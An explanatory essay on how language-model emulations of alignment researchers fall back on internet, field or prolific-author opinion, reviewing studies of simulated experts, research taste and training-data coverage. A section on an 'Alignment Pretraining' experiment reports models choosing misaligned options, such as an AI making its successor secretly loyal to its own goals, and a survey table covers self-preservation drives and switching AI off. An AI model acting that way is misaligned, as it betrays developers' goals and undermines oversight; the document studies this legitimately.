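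Even the best models often did worse than giving every answer the same probability on questions about manipulating other people or believing in conspiracy theories. All of the models were post-trained, and Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for them to predict people with such views. An emulation that runs on an assistant model is therefore unlikely to fall back on the cruder parts of internet opinion, however common they are in the pretraining data.

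When Hu and colleagues asked for the answers of a specific group, the top models did worse than they had for the whole population. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and by 5.0 for political groups, but by only 1.2 for gender. The team picked questions on which groups differ, which exaggerates the losses. Still, the hardest groups were those people belong to because of their beliefs, and alignment researchers are arguably such a group.

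### When an emulation leaves its subject

Several of a researcher's papers in a base model's prompt are strong evidence about who is speaking, and as in the compute cap example, they shift weight to her field. Suppose the field then gets 84% of the weight and the web at large gets 16%. If the next question is about a familiar subject in the field's own language, it gives no reason to change that estimate.

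Now suppose the question is about rent control and uses the wording of an opinion poll. Text like that rarely follows alignment papers, and the model may treat it as a sign that someone else's text has begun. If it is 20 times as likely to come from the web at large, the field's weight drops to 21%. (These numbers are invented too.)

The field's own answer also becomes less informative. Alignment researchers have published little about rent control, so a base model can only infer their views from those of people who write similarly, such as other educated people who post online. Even if the model gave the field the same weight, its answer would move toward general opinion, and a reader couldn't tell this from a shift in weight away from the field.

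If this reasoning is right, general internet opinion should show least on the field's core subjects, most on unrelated subjects, and somewhere in between on AI policy. Nobody seems to have tested this on an emulated researcher, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The shrunken group differences are the best support for this fallback. If a model given one line about the speaker's politics still answers economic questions partly like the general population, it might do so even more when given a stack of papers with nothing about economics. Santurkar and colleagues also found that the group a model most resembled changed with the topic. Even the liberal post-trained models they tested were closest to conservatives on religion. But some of that may be the same artifact of evenly divided groups.

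Kang's results point the other way. In one experiment, base models wrote life stories in reply to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself", and Kang matched the stories to survey respondents with similar demographics. Base models came closer to Pew's survey results with a life story in the prompt than with the usual short description of a person. Life stories presumably cover few of the subjects Pew asks about, so context about a person seems to help even on subjects it doesn't cover. However, a technical paper reveals almost nothing about its author's upbringing, money and values, which a life story covers in detail. Adding a researcher's blog posts and casual writing to her papers may therefore make an emulation much better outside her specialty.

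There is also evidence that a professional subject alone can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), researchers told ChatGPT that it was an AI expert in a genre of music, without mentioning values, then measured the values it expressed. It put more weight on tradition as an expert in gospel or classical music, and more on power and achievement as an expert in hip-hop. An emulation with alignment papers in its prompt might likewise answer the rent control question as a stereotyped alignment researcher would, instead of falling back on general internet opinion.

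That experiment used a post-trained model, and in Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, only the post-trained models exaggerated group differences. Suppose the same pattern held for researchers, and alignment researchers really differed from the public by 0.20 in total variation distance on rent control. Emulations from a base model would then understate the difference, at about 0.14, while emulations from an assistant would overstate it, at about 0.40.

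Someone could test the prediction by asking a base model three sets of questions, on interpretability, AI policy and ordinary politics. The model would answer each set with the researcher's papers in its prompt, with equally long papers from an unrelated field, and with no papers. If her papers change the answers on interpretability much more than the unrelated papers do, but change the answers on politics no more than the unrelated papers do, the emulation is falling back on general opinion for politics. The answers should be in free text, since the probabilities of multiple-choice letters could make a base model with no opinion look like one with moderate opinions.

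Most builders will never see this fallback in its pure form, because the strongest models available to them are assistants, and post-training has changed the opinions those models learned from the web. The fallback matters more to someone who follows the LessWrong recipe with an open base model, which has not been trained as an assistant and so draws on general internet opinion directly where the researcher's record has no answer.

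## The consensus of the researcher's field as the fallback

Given the choice, most builders would probably have an emulation fall back on the consensus of the researcher's field. When a researcher has never written about compute caps, the typical view among her colleagues is a reasonable guess at hers, and a better one than the mix of views on the web or the position of an AI company's assistant. But a model can only fall back on a consensus it has learned. A tester can check this by comparing the answers of a field-only persona with those of real members of the field. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment researchers. In other fields, the results range from a fairly close match to almost no agreement.

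### Simulated physicists and philosophers

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, tried this on the debate between scientific realists and instrumentalists. Realists think successful science describes the world as it really is, so electrons exist whether or not anyone has a theory about them. Instrumentalists think theories are only tools for predicting what people observe. In an existing survey, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements about the debate from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). Pizzochero and Dellaferrera simulated every participant with GPT-3.5-turbo, which came out before the survey results and so can't have memorized them.

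Each physicist's prompt contained the person's subfield and years in research, and whether their work was more theoretical or experimental and more basic or applied. It contained nothing about philosophy, so the persona was close to field-only. The philosophers' prompts also gave the position each person had chosen in the debate, which makes that half of the experiment less useful for testing a fallback.

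The simulated physicists' average rating differed from the real physicists' average by 8.4 points on a typical statement. The gap was under 10 points for 21 of the 30 statements. It was smallest, at 0.3 points, for "Electrons exist", and largest, at 24.6 points, for a statement that general relativity is a useful tool and not the revelation of an underlying order of nature. For philosophers, the typical gap was 8.9 points, even though the prompts included their positions. A different survey on the same subject gave a gap of 7.2 points for physicists. Newer models did no better on the original survey, with gaps of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano.

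A gap of about 8 points seems small, but Pizzochero and Dellaferrera don't compare it with an empty persona. An assistant not told to be a physicist might have given similar ratings, since most educated writers would agree that electrons exist. The assigned profession seems to have mattered somewhat, because the simulated physicists were more realist than the simulated philosophers, as in real life. But the two simulated groups differed by only 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 among the real participants.

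Both simulated groups also favored realism less than their human counterparts did, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.6 for philosophers. This may simply reflect the model's tendency to give moderate answers. Or the model may have learned about the debate mainly from philosophers, who have written at length about the arguments against realism, while most physicists take electrons for granted and never write about the question.

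### What a matching average leaves out

In Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's study, the simulated physicists agreed with one another far more than the real ones did. On a typical statement, the standard deviation of the real ratings was 14.7 points larger. The simulated ratings formed a bell shape around one value, while the real ones either covered the whole scale fairly evenly or piled up at one end. Simulated participants who agreed with realist statements also rejected instrumentalist ones more reliably than real participants did. This consistency is a flaw in an emulation, because real researchers hold views that don't fit together neatly.

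An emulation has to predict one person, and a good average may be of little help with that. If the real ratings of a statement are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is 100/√12, or 28.9 points. An emulation that always gives the field's exact average will therefore miss a randomly chosen physicist by about 28.9 points. If its idea of the average is itself wrong by 8.4 points, the typical error becomes:

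√(28.9² + 8.4²) = 30.1

Knowing the average perfectly would reduce the error by just over a point. The same 8.4-point error in the average matters much more when a field mostly agrees. If the standard deviation is only 8 points, an emulation that knows the exact average has a typical error of 8, and one that is off by 8.4 points has a typical error of 11.6. Field consensus is a good fallback when the field does mostly agree, but a simulated field will appear to agree on almost everything.

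### Simulated security experts

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, got much worse results with people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. They surveyed six practitioners about the use of AI in their centers. Six models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama models, then played each person ten times, using details such as their role, industry and organization size.

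The models' answers rarely matched the practitioners' or one another's. Even the same model playing the same person changed some of its answers between runs. The practitioners also disagreed among themselves, since they were drawing on different experience and workplaces. The models tended to give moderate answers that sounded like general best practice, whichever person they were playing.

The team then asked the models to describe a whole group. In one test, each model had to reproduce the results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners' views on security alarms. Each model now gave nearly the same distribution of answers every time, and the distributions were broadly similar across models. They resembled the real results overall, but gave too much weight to answers few practitioners had chosen. In another test, the models had to reproduce the results of annual industry surveys from 2017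 to 2025 (there was none for 2020). They did poorly in every year, including years well before their training ended, and their answers didn't follow the changes in the profession. If this happens with alignment too, an emulation's idea of the field's consensus could be years out of date or match no particular year.

The first test covered only six people, and all the tests used fairly old models, so these results don't show what a current frontier model would do. But the models reproduced their own distributions much better than they reproduced the practitioners', so stable answers are no evidence of accuracy.

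Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The experts estimated each of ten factors for AI systems that could solve progressively harder hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates while playing five invented experts with different specialties. Its estimates agreed well with the real experts' in some cases and poorly in others.

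On probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These errors compound because the total risk is a product:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

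If the simulated experts put each of the three quantities 40% too low (an invented figure) and got the probability exactly right, their total would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22% of the human figure. In the actual study, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human ones. The human experts' estimates of total risk had longer tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has observed such systems, but the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern. The human estimates may not be closer to the truth, but an emulation is supposed to give the expert's answer, and its estimates of the quantities would have been much more conservative than the expert's.

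### Why the results differ

No team varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation involves some guesswork. One likely cause is how much has been written about the questions. Philosophers have argued about scientific realism for a century, and a model's training data will contain their arguments in many forms. Security analysts are busy and often bound by confidentiality, so they rarely publish about how their own centers work.

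The type of question also matters. Responding to "Electrons exist" takes an opinion, which a model can piece together from arguments it has read. Giarimpampa and colleagues asked about things like how much AI a practitioner's own center used, which knowledge of the profession can't reveal. The human and simulated experts also had less room to disagree about probabilities than about quantities. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and Murray and colleagues gave everyone the same starting estimate of the risk without AI. The number of attackers has no such upper limit, and the human experts themselves varied much more on it.

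The amount of agreement in the field and the way each team measured success also matter. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera compared averages over hundreds of people, which hide disagreement. Giarimpampa and colleagues compared individual answers from six people who disagreed with one another, so even a model with perfect knowledge of the profession would have scored badly. If the two teams had swapped methods, the simulated physicists might have done poorly and the simulated analysts somewhat better.

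Questions for an emulated alignment researcher include all of these types. People have argued at length online about whether interpretability will be enough to make AI safe, so a model might know roughly where the field stands. If someone asks how many researchers will work on alignment in 2030, the model has to give a number, which could be far too low without anyone noticing. If someone asks what her team does before running a risky experiment, only her own record could help. The amount of text about alignment in the model's training data matters for the first two questions but not the third.

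### Written field opinion

Even a model that has read everything a field has published knows only what those publications suggest the field believes, which can differ from what its members would say in private. Published research, like the web, overrepresents the people who write most. A successful line of research produces many papers by people who believe in it, while those who doubt it usually work on something else and say little about their doubts.

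The best data on such a gap come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers whether they agreed with a list of statements about their field, and then what percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree. They report the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

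| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems could be solved with better data and more accurate models | 25% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from neighboring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
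| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51% | 49% |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse | 59% | 57% |

The largest gap between expected and actual opinion was on scaling, the idea that bigger models and more data will be enough. The researchers expected their colleagues to be almost evenly divided on it, but five out of six disagreed. Michael and colleagues quote the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who surveyed their own profession and suggested that a field's received wisdom may reflect "what most people think most people think".

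Some of the gaps may come from uncertainty rather than false belief. A researcher who has no idea what colleagues think will probably guess near 50%, and every average prediction in the table is closer to 50% than the most lopsided real results are. But uncertainty can't explain why the researchers got the order wrong. They expected the claim about scaling to be more popular than the claim that solving some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, but 17% agreed with the first and 50% with the second.

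A modest difference in how much people write could create a false impression of this size. If 17% of a field believes in scaling and each believer writes 4.3 times as much about it as each doubter, the share of text in favor is:

(0.17 × 4.3) / (0.17 × 4.3 + 0.83) = 0.47

The figure of 4.3 is chosen to give the researchers' average prediction. Nobody measured how much each side wrote, and people also form impressions of a field from talks, social media and conversations. Michael and colleagues suggest that prominent or controversial voices get too much attention, and that the field's critics may be less likely to speak up in public. They also found that the 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest average errors, although most differences between confidence levels were too small to be meaningful.

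Nearly three-quarters of the survey's respondents worked at universities, 58% were in the United States, and Asian researchers were badly underrepresented. Academics were more likely than people in industry to want more interdisciplinary work, but 68% of the industry respondents wanted it too, well above the predicted 53%, so the mix of respondents doesn't explain the whole gap. Opinions on scaling have surely changed since the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the numbers shouldn't be taken as the field's present views.

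The researchers predicted some well-known controversies accurately, such as whether language models can understand language. Michael and colleagues think the field knew these questions were controversial. A model may also do well on them, because people who write about an open controversy often mention that others disagree. It is more likely to be wrong about a view that authors treat as settled, or that most people hold but few defend in print.

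If an emulated NLP researcher from 2022 had never written about scaling, her field's true consensus would imply a 17% chance that she believed in it. A model that shared her colleagues' impression of the field would estimate 47%. Alignment researchers made similar errors about their own community in Berg and colleagues' survey. It is an extrapolation to say that models share these errors, because a model has read thousands of obscure papers that no single researcher has time for, but has never talked to anyone at a conference.

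The difference between written and private opinion may also explain some of the other results. Security professionals write much more about how a center should work than about how their own does, which would fit the simulated analysts' preference for best practice. A tester could check this by privately surveying members of a field about statements assumed in its literature. If the field-only persona's answers resemble the literature and differ from the survey, the emulation is falling back on written field opinion.

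### Do models share a field's research taste?

Members of a field also share a sense of which problems matter and which methods are worth trying, often called research taste. A survey wouldn't ask about it, but it affects an emulation whenever someone asks what the researcher would work on next.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared what models propose with what researchers went on to publish. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Six language models searched this literature and wrote over 90,000 research proposals. The team then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026, looking at both the sources they cited and their ideas. To compare ideas, another language model judged whether a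 proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution.

New papers differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues measured how well the 2026 papers matched each other and used that as the human level. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of the human level on sources and 18% on ideas. No group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

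The models matched the field's problems more often than its approaches. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with one of the papers most similar to them, and 4% shared an approach. When each proposal started from an assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched 10% of the papers on the problem and 0.9% on the approach, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's matched 1.8% and 0.1%. Approaches are more specific than problems, so even researchers seldom choose the same one. But both models fell proportionally further below the human rate on approaches than on problems.

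For example, some models are made of many parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Loading an expert that isn't already in memory is slow. The human researchers trained the model's router, which picks the experts, to favor ones it had used recently. Qwen3.8-27B instead proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding a system to predict which experts it would need and load them early. Both ideas are reasonable, and a reader who knew only the field and the problem couldn't easily say which one a particular researcher would prefer.

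One version of the experiment used a field-only persona, telling the model only that it was a researcher in the area. Its proposals often repeated the same subjects. In automated research, Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals as there were human papers, but the proposals covered only 36 distinct tasks, compared with 200 in the papers. Assigning topics raised this to 125, and also letting the models read each other's proposals raised it to 192. But the ideas matched the human papers hardly any better, so knowing the field's full range of subjects wasn't enough to find its approaches.

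The two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14%, even though they may have seen some of the 2026 papers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest, so the measure reflects resemblance to human ideas more than quality. The gap was narrowest in automated research, the smallest and newest area. Zhong and colleagues think this is because the community there has fewer directions to choose from. Alignment is a small field too, but how well a model knows it also depends on how well the training data covers it.

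A proposal that no paper matched could be a good idea that the field had missed. To check, the team asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, the reviewers gave the proposals 50 and the papers 71. Proposals that no paper matched scored slightly lower than the rest, at 47. These look like weaker ideas rather than overlooked ones, but the comparison favors the papers, because researchers had usually tried those ideas and found that they worked before publishing, and nobody had tried the proposals.

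Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, described the goal and the results so far of 19 recent machine learning papers to eight models. The models then chose between two next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders. Across the models, the authors' next step was chosen in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other next step in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%. For the remaining pairs, the model's choice changed with the order.

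Random choice would pick the authors' direction in both orders 25% of the time, so the models had some information about the authors' preferences. But the authors' direction was closer in wording and subject to the project description in 64 of the 80 pairs, so a rule that always picked the closer option would have scored 80%, higher than any of the models.

On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models disagreed with the authors and consistently chose the other direction. Many of these models chose to test whether the result would hold at a larger scale or in other settings, rather than improve the method or pursue a practical application. The models may share a view about what research to do next, although eight models choosing between the same two options will sometimes agree by chance.

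For the cases where a model had consistently rejected the authors' direction, Trehan and Chopra then asked it to predict what the authors would choose, which is very similar to an emulation's task. The models mostly kept their previous answers, and when they changed, they were more likely to become inconsistent between the two orders than to switch to the authors' choice. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, however, switched more often than they had after other wording changes. On one project, Opus had first chosen to make AI agents more reliable over long tasks, but when asked about the authors, it noticed that a weakness in the reported results pointed to their choice. Asking about the person can therefore lead some models to use evidence they would otherwise ignore.

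Human researchers may not be much better at this task. In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order and gave their own preference, not a prediction, so their score isn't directly comparable with the models'. On the same kind of score, which counts half of a model's inconsistent answers as agreeing with the authors, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, gets about 76% on the full set. If informed people disagree with the authors' next step nearly four times in ten, an emulation that perfectly reproduced the field's taste would still often be wrong about what one researcher would do next.

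## How coverage of a small field shifts the fallback

Alignment is a small field, so a model's training data may cover it thinly. If so, the model will probably draw its opinions from elsewhere. Most research on coverage is about facts, not opinions, but it gives a rough idea of how much text a model needs to learn something.

### How much text it takes to learn a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in a model's training data from which it could have learned the answer to a trivia question. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

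Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, the largest model in the main comparison, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The questions with few documents weren't simply harder, since people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest.

The team also trained a smaller model twice, once on C4, a large collection of web text, and once on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full C4. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few. This is good evidence that the first model's knowledge came from those documents.

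Coverage varies from question to question within a field, because a model needs training documents that mention a question's subject and answer together. When the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. If opinions work the same way, a model could be trained on thousands of pages about alignment researchers and thousands more about compute caps and still fail to predict what alignment researchers think of compute caps.

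Another early project, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), turned facts from a public database into questions and recorded how popular each subject was. According to *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025), accuracy was strongly correlated with popularity, but this line of research has mostly used general-knowledge questions and neglected specialist fields such as biomedicine.

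Larger models learn more rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to answer questions about rare facts well. That was a long extrapolation from their largest model, which had 176 billion. More recent results still show a strong dependence on training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all of the training data. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the material was in its training data, and about 44% when the questions concerned later events. The 44% is probably too low, because the team kept only the later questions that every version had already failed in open-ended form.

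Ye and colleagues also looked at facts about things that appear only once in the training data. A simple classifier recovered the right information from the models' activations 84% of the time, while the models answered correctly only 54% of the time. So a model may have learned more about a small field than its answers show, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

An earlier method had labeled questions unanswerable if Pythia, an older open model, didn't get them right every time. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched Pythia's training data and found the answers to 94.7% of those questions. So if an emulated alignment researcher gets the field's views wrong, that alone doesn't show that the field's writing was missing from the training data.

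### The coverage hypothesis

Reading more documents about Dante's birthplace makes the answer clearer because they all give the same one. Writers disagree about compute caps, and a model that reads more about the subject gets better at predicting what people write about it. This suggests that when a researcher's personal record doesn't answer a question, what the emulation falls back on changes as coverage of the researcher's field grows.

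| Coverage of the small field | Where the fallback drifts | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | House views in a post-trained model, general internet opinion in a base model | The model can barely recognize the field or predict its views |
| Moderate | The nearest large field, which for alignment is machine learning | The model recognizes a kind of AI researcher and fills the gaps with what AI researchers usually think |
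| Thick | The small field's most prolific authors | The model has learned the field's views in proportion to how much each member writes |

A standard formula for combining a starting guess with evidence shows how the shift from moderate to thick coverage might work:

estimate = (n × t + k × m) / (n + k)

Here, m is the share of people in the large field who support a compute cap, and t is the share of support for the cap in the small field's writing. The variable n is the number of relevant documents, and k is the number of documents that would count as much as the starting guess.

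Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of machine learning researchers and 80% of alignment researchers support a cap, but that 90% of alignment writing on the subject is in favor because supporters write more. If k is 200, the model's estimate of alignment researchers' support is 52% after 10 documents, 70% after 200, 80% after 600 and 89% after 10,000. The estimate is right at 600 documents only because the pull toward the 50% figure cancels out the overrepresentation of supporters, and more documents make it worse. The formula doesn't describe thin coverage well, because a model that has seen 10 documents probably gives the field little weight, as in the earlier mixture example.

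The hypothesis is an extrapolation from results about facts, and the evidence for each part of it is indirect.

### Thin coverage and the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to testing what happens when a model's training data leaves out AI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). One model got ordinary web text. For another, the team replaced the 9.30% of pretraining data that a blocklist flagged as related to AI with repeats of other documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

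Each model then answered questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two choices. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on 2,671 of the questions.

| Training data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
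|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The machine-written documents described situations like those in these questions, but the results were similar on 1,503 other questions for which the team had written no documents. On that second set, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 40% of the time, the filtered model 22%, and the model with added text about aligned AI 6%. Adding text about misaligned AI made no difference on this set.

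The effects weakened but persisted after the models went through identical post-training. The benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 6, and that of adding text about aligned AI from 36 to between 22 and 24. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

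The experiment measured how a model acts when told it is an AI. It didn't measure what the model knew about alignment research or test how it answers as an alignment researcher. But it shows that the amount and tone of text on a subject can change a model's default behavior in a way that survives post-training. This makes it more plausible that text about alignment also affects an emulation's default opinions.

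A second set of tests is closer to the thin-coverage part of the hypothesis. The team gave the base models a personality questionnaire, again telling them they were AI systems. The filtered model's answers were nearer to random choice than the others', probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. After post-training, most of the differences between models on negative traits such as narcissism disappeared. This fits the idea that post-training supplies the answer when pretraining doesn't. However, post-training directly shapes how the assistant behaves, and it may do much less to teach a model what alignment researchers think if pretraining hasn't.

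The blocklist was also very broad, since the aim was to miss as little AI text as possible. It flagged any document with a term such as "transformer" or the name of an AI lab, and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". For example, it removed a news story about the ethics of military AI that mentioned a robot for finding land mines. The 9.30% therefore doesn't measure how much alignment writing the data contained. Because the filter also removed so much text about machine learning, the experiment can't show what a model would fall back on if only alignment writing were missing.

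The missing knowledge did not lower scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, where the ordinary and filtered models both scored 0.53. Good benchmark results therefore don't show that a model covers any particular small field.

### Moderate coverage and the machine learning researcher

The evidence that a model falls back on the opinions of the nearest large field is weaker. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's simulated physicists and philosophers differed less from each other than the real ones did, and Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models understated the differences between groups of Americans. Both results suggest that models make neighboring groups too similar. But neither team varied the amount of text about a group, so coverage may not be the cause.

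If an emulated alignment researcher did fall back on machine learning, it would often be badly wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea underlies many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The survey's abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

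The experts also rated how much they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
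| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

An emulation that fell back on the opinions of machine learning researchers would rate the statement about turning AI off near 3, while almost all safety researchers strongly disagree with it. The fallback would do no harm on whether safety work wastes time, because the groups mostly agree. The safety researchers were also more confident that current methods could lead to AGI, so the emulation would put their expected date for AGI too late and underestimate how much they worry about it.

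The safety researchers' figures are very rough. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program, and only about 10% of the people Field invited took part. But the direction of the gap fits another result from the survey. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

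This could reflect what people have read, or people who were already worried may have read more. Either way, a model trained on a lot of machine learning writing and little alignment writing may resemble the second group. It would have learned what a neural network is but not why someone might doubt that a switch is enough. The views common in machine learning would be a better substitute for some alignment researchers' views than for others'. Someone who works on interpretability and came from a machine learning lab may share many of them, while someone who came from philosophy probably shares fewer.

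### Thick coverage and the most prolific authors

A model that has read a lot of a field's writing should learn the field's opinions as they appear in that writing, which overrepresents the people who write the most. In a small field, this bias can favor just a few people. Someone who has blogged every week for fifteen years could account for a noticeable share of the text in a field of a few hundred people, while no single person writes much of a large field's text.

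Ceron and colleagues' results on political positions suggest that models pick up opinions roughly in proportion to the amount of text expressing them. Models could also treat prominence itself as information. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training data of an OLMo 2 model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, but most appear rarely. Countries with more mentions tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could often guess which of two countries is larger by choosing the more familiar name.

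A model that used the same shortcut on people might assume that the most discussed opinion in alignment is the most common one. The shortcut works reasonably well for the size of countries, but a view can be famous because its author writes well or because others keep arguing with it. An emulation of a little-known alignment researcher could then give a famous researcher's answer when the personal record doesn't cover a question.

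A tester could check for this with questions on which the field's best-known authors disagree with most of its members. If the emulation gives the famous authors' answers to most of these questions, it is probably following the amount of text that supports each view.

### How much alignment writing models have read

To place alignment on this scale, someone would need to count the alignment writing in a model's training data. A crude count is fairly easy for some datasets. Willison (2023) describes a *Washington Post* tool that shows how much text C4 contains from any website. His own blog, with about 190,000 tokens, ranked 106,649th and made up 0.0001% of the total. A forum with a hundred times as much text would make up only about 0.01% of C4. Anyone could use the same tool to look up the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where alignment researchers post a lot of their work.

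A small share doesn't necessarily mean thin coverage, since Kandpal and colleagues' results depend on the number of relevant documents. Counting websites also misses papers, copies on other sites, and discussions elsewhere, and it doesn't separate the subjects within a site. The Alignment Forum might contain hundreds of posts on interpretability and very few that give their authors' views on compute caps.

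Phrase searches would give counts for particular questions, but Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, point out that exact searches miss the same knowledge in other words. A search for "compute cap" would miss a post about limiting the size of training runs. Names cause a similar problem. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a count of something under all its names predicted Pythia's accuracy better than a count under one particular name. A careful count would therefore include every common term for a concept.

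Kusuma and colleagues' method would work better. They first searched Pythia's training data for documents containing the keywords of a question and its answer. If that found nothing useful, they looked for passages with a similar meaning. A language model then judged whether the text found by either search answered the question. Its judgments matched those of human readers 82.8% of the time, while the readers agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. For an opinion question, the judge could instead decide whether a passage shows what an alignment researcher thinks, and which side that person takes.

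Asking the model how much it knows wouldn't work. When the largest OLMo 2 model judged whether its own answers were correct, it was right 80% to 84% of the time on material from its training data, but about 54% of the time on the later events, barely better than chance.

Once a tester has collected the field's statements, the number that appear only once is also informative. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, use this quantity, the monofact rate:

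monofact rate = statements that appear exactly once / total number of documents, with one statement in each

The rate estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new to the model. Suppose a tester finds 500 documents in which an alignment researcher takes a position on AI policy, and 200 of the positions appear only once. The rate is 0.4, so about 40% of the positions researchers take next will probably be new to the model. If the rate were 0.02 because the same few positions kept recurring, the model would have seen nearly everything the field tends to say.

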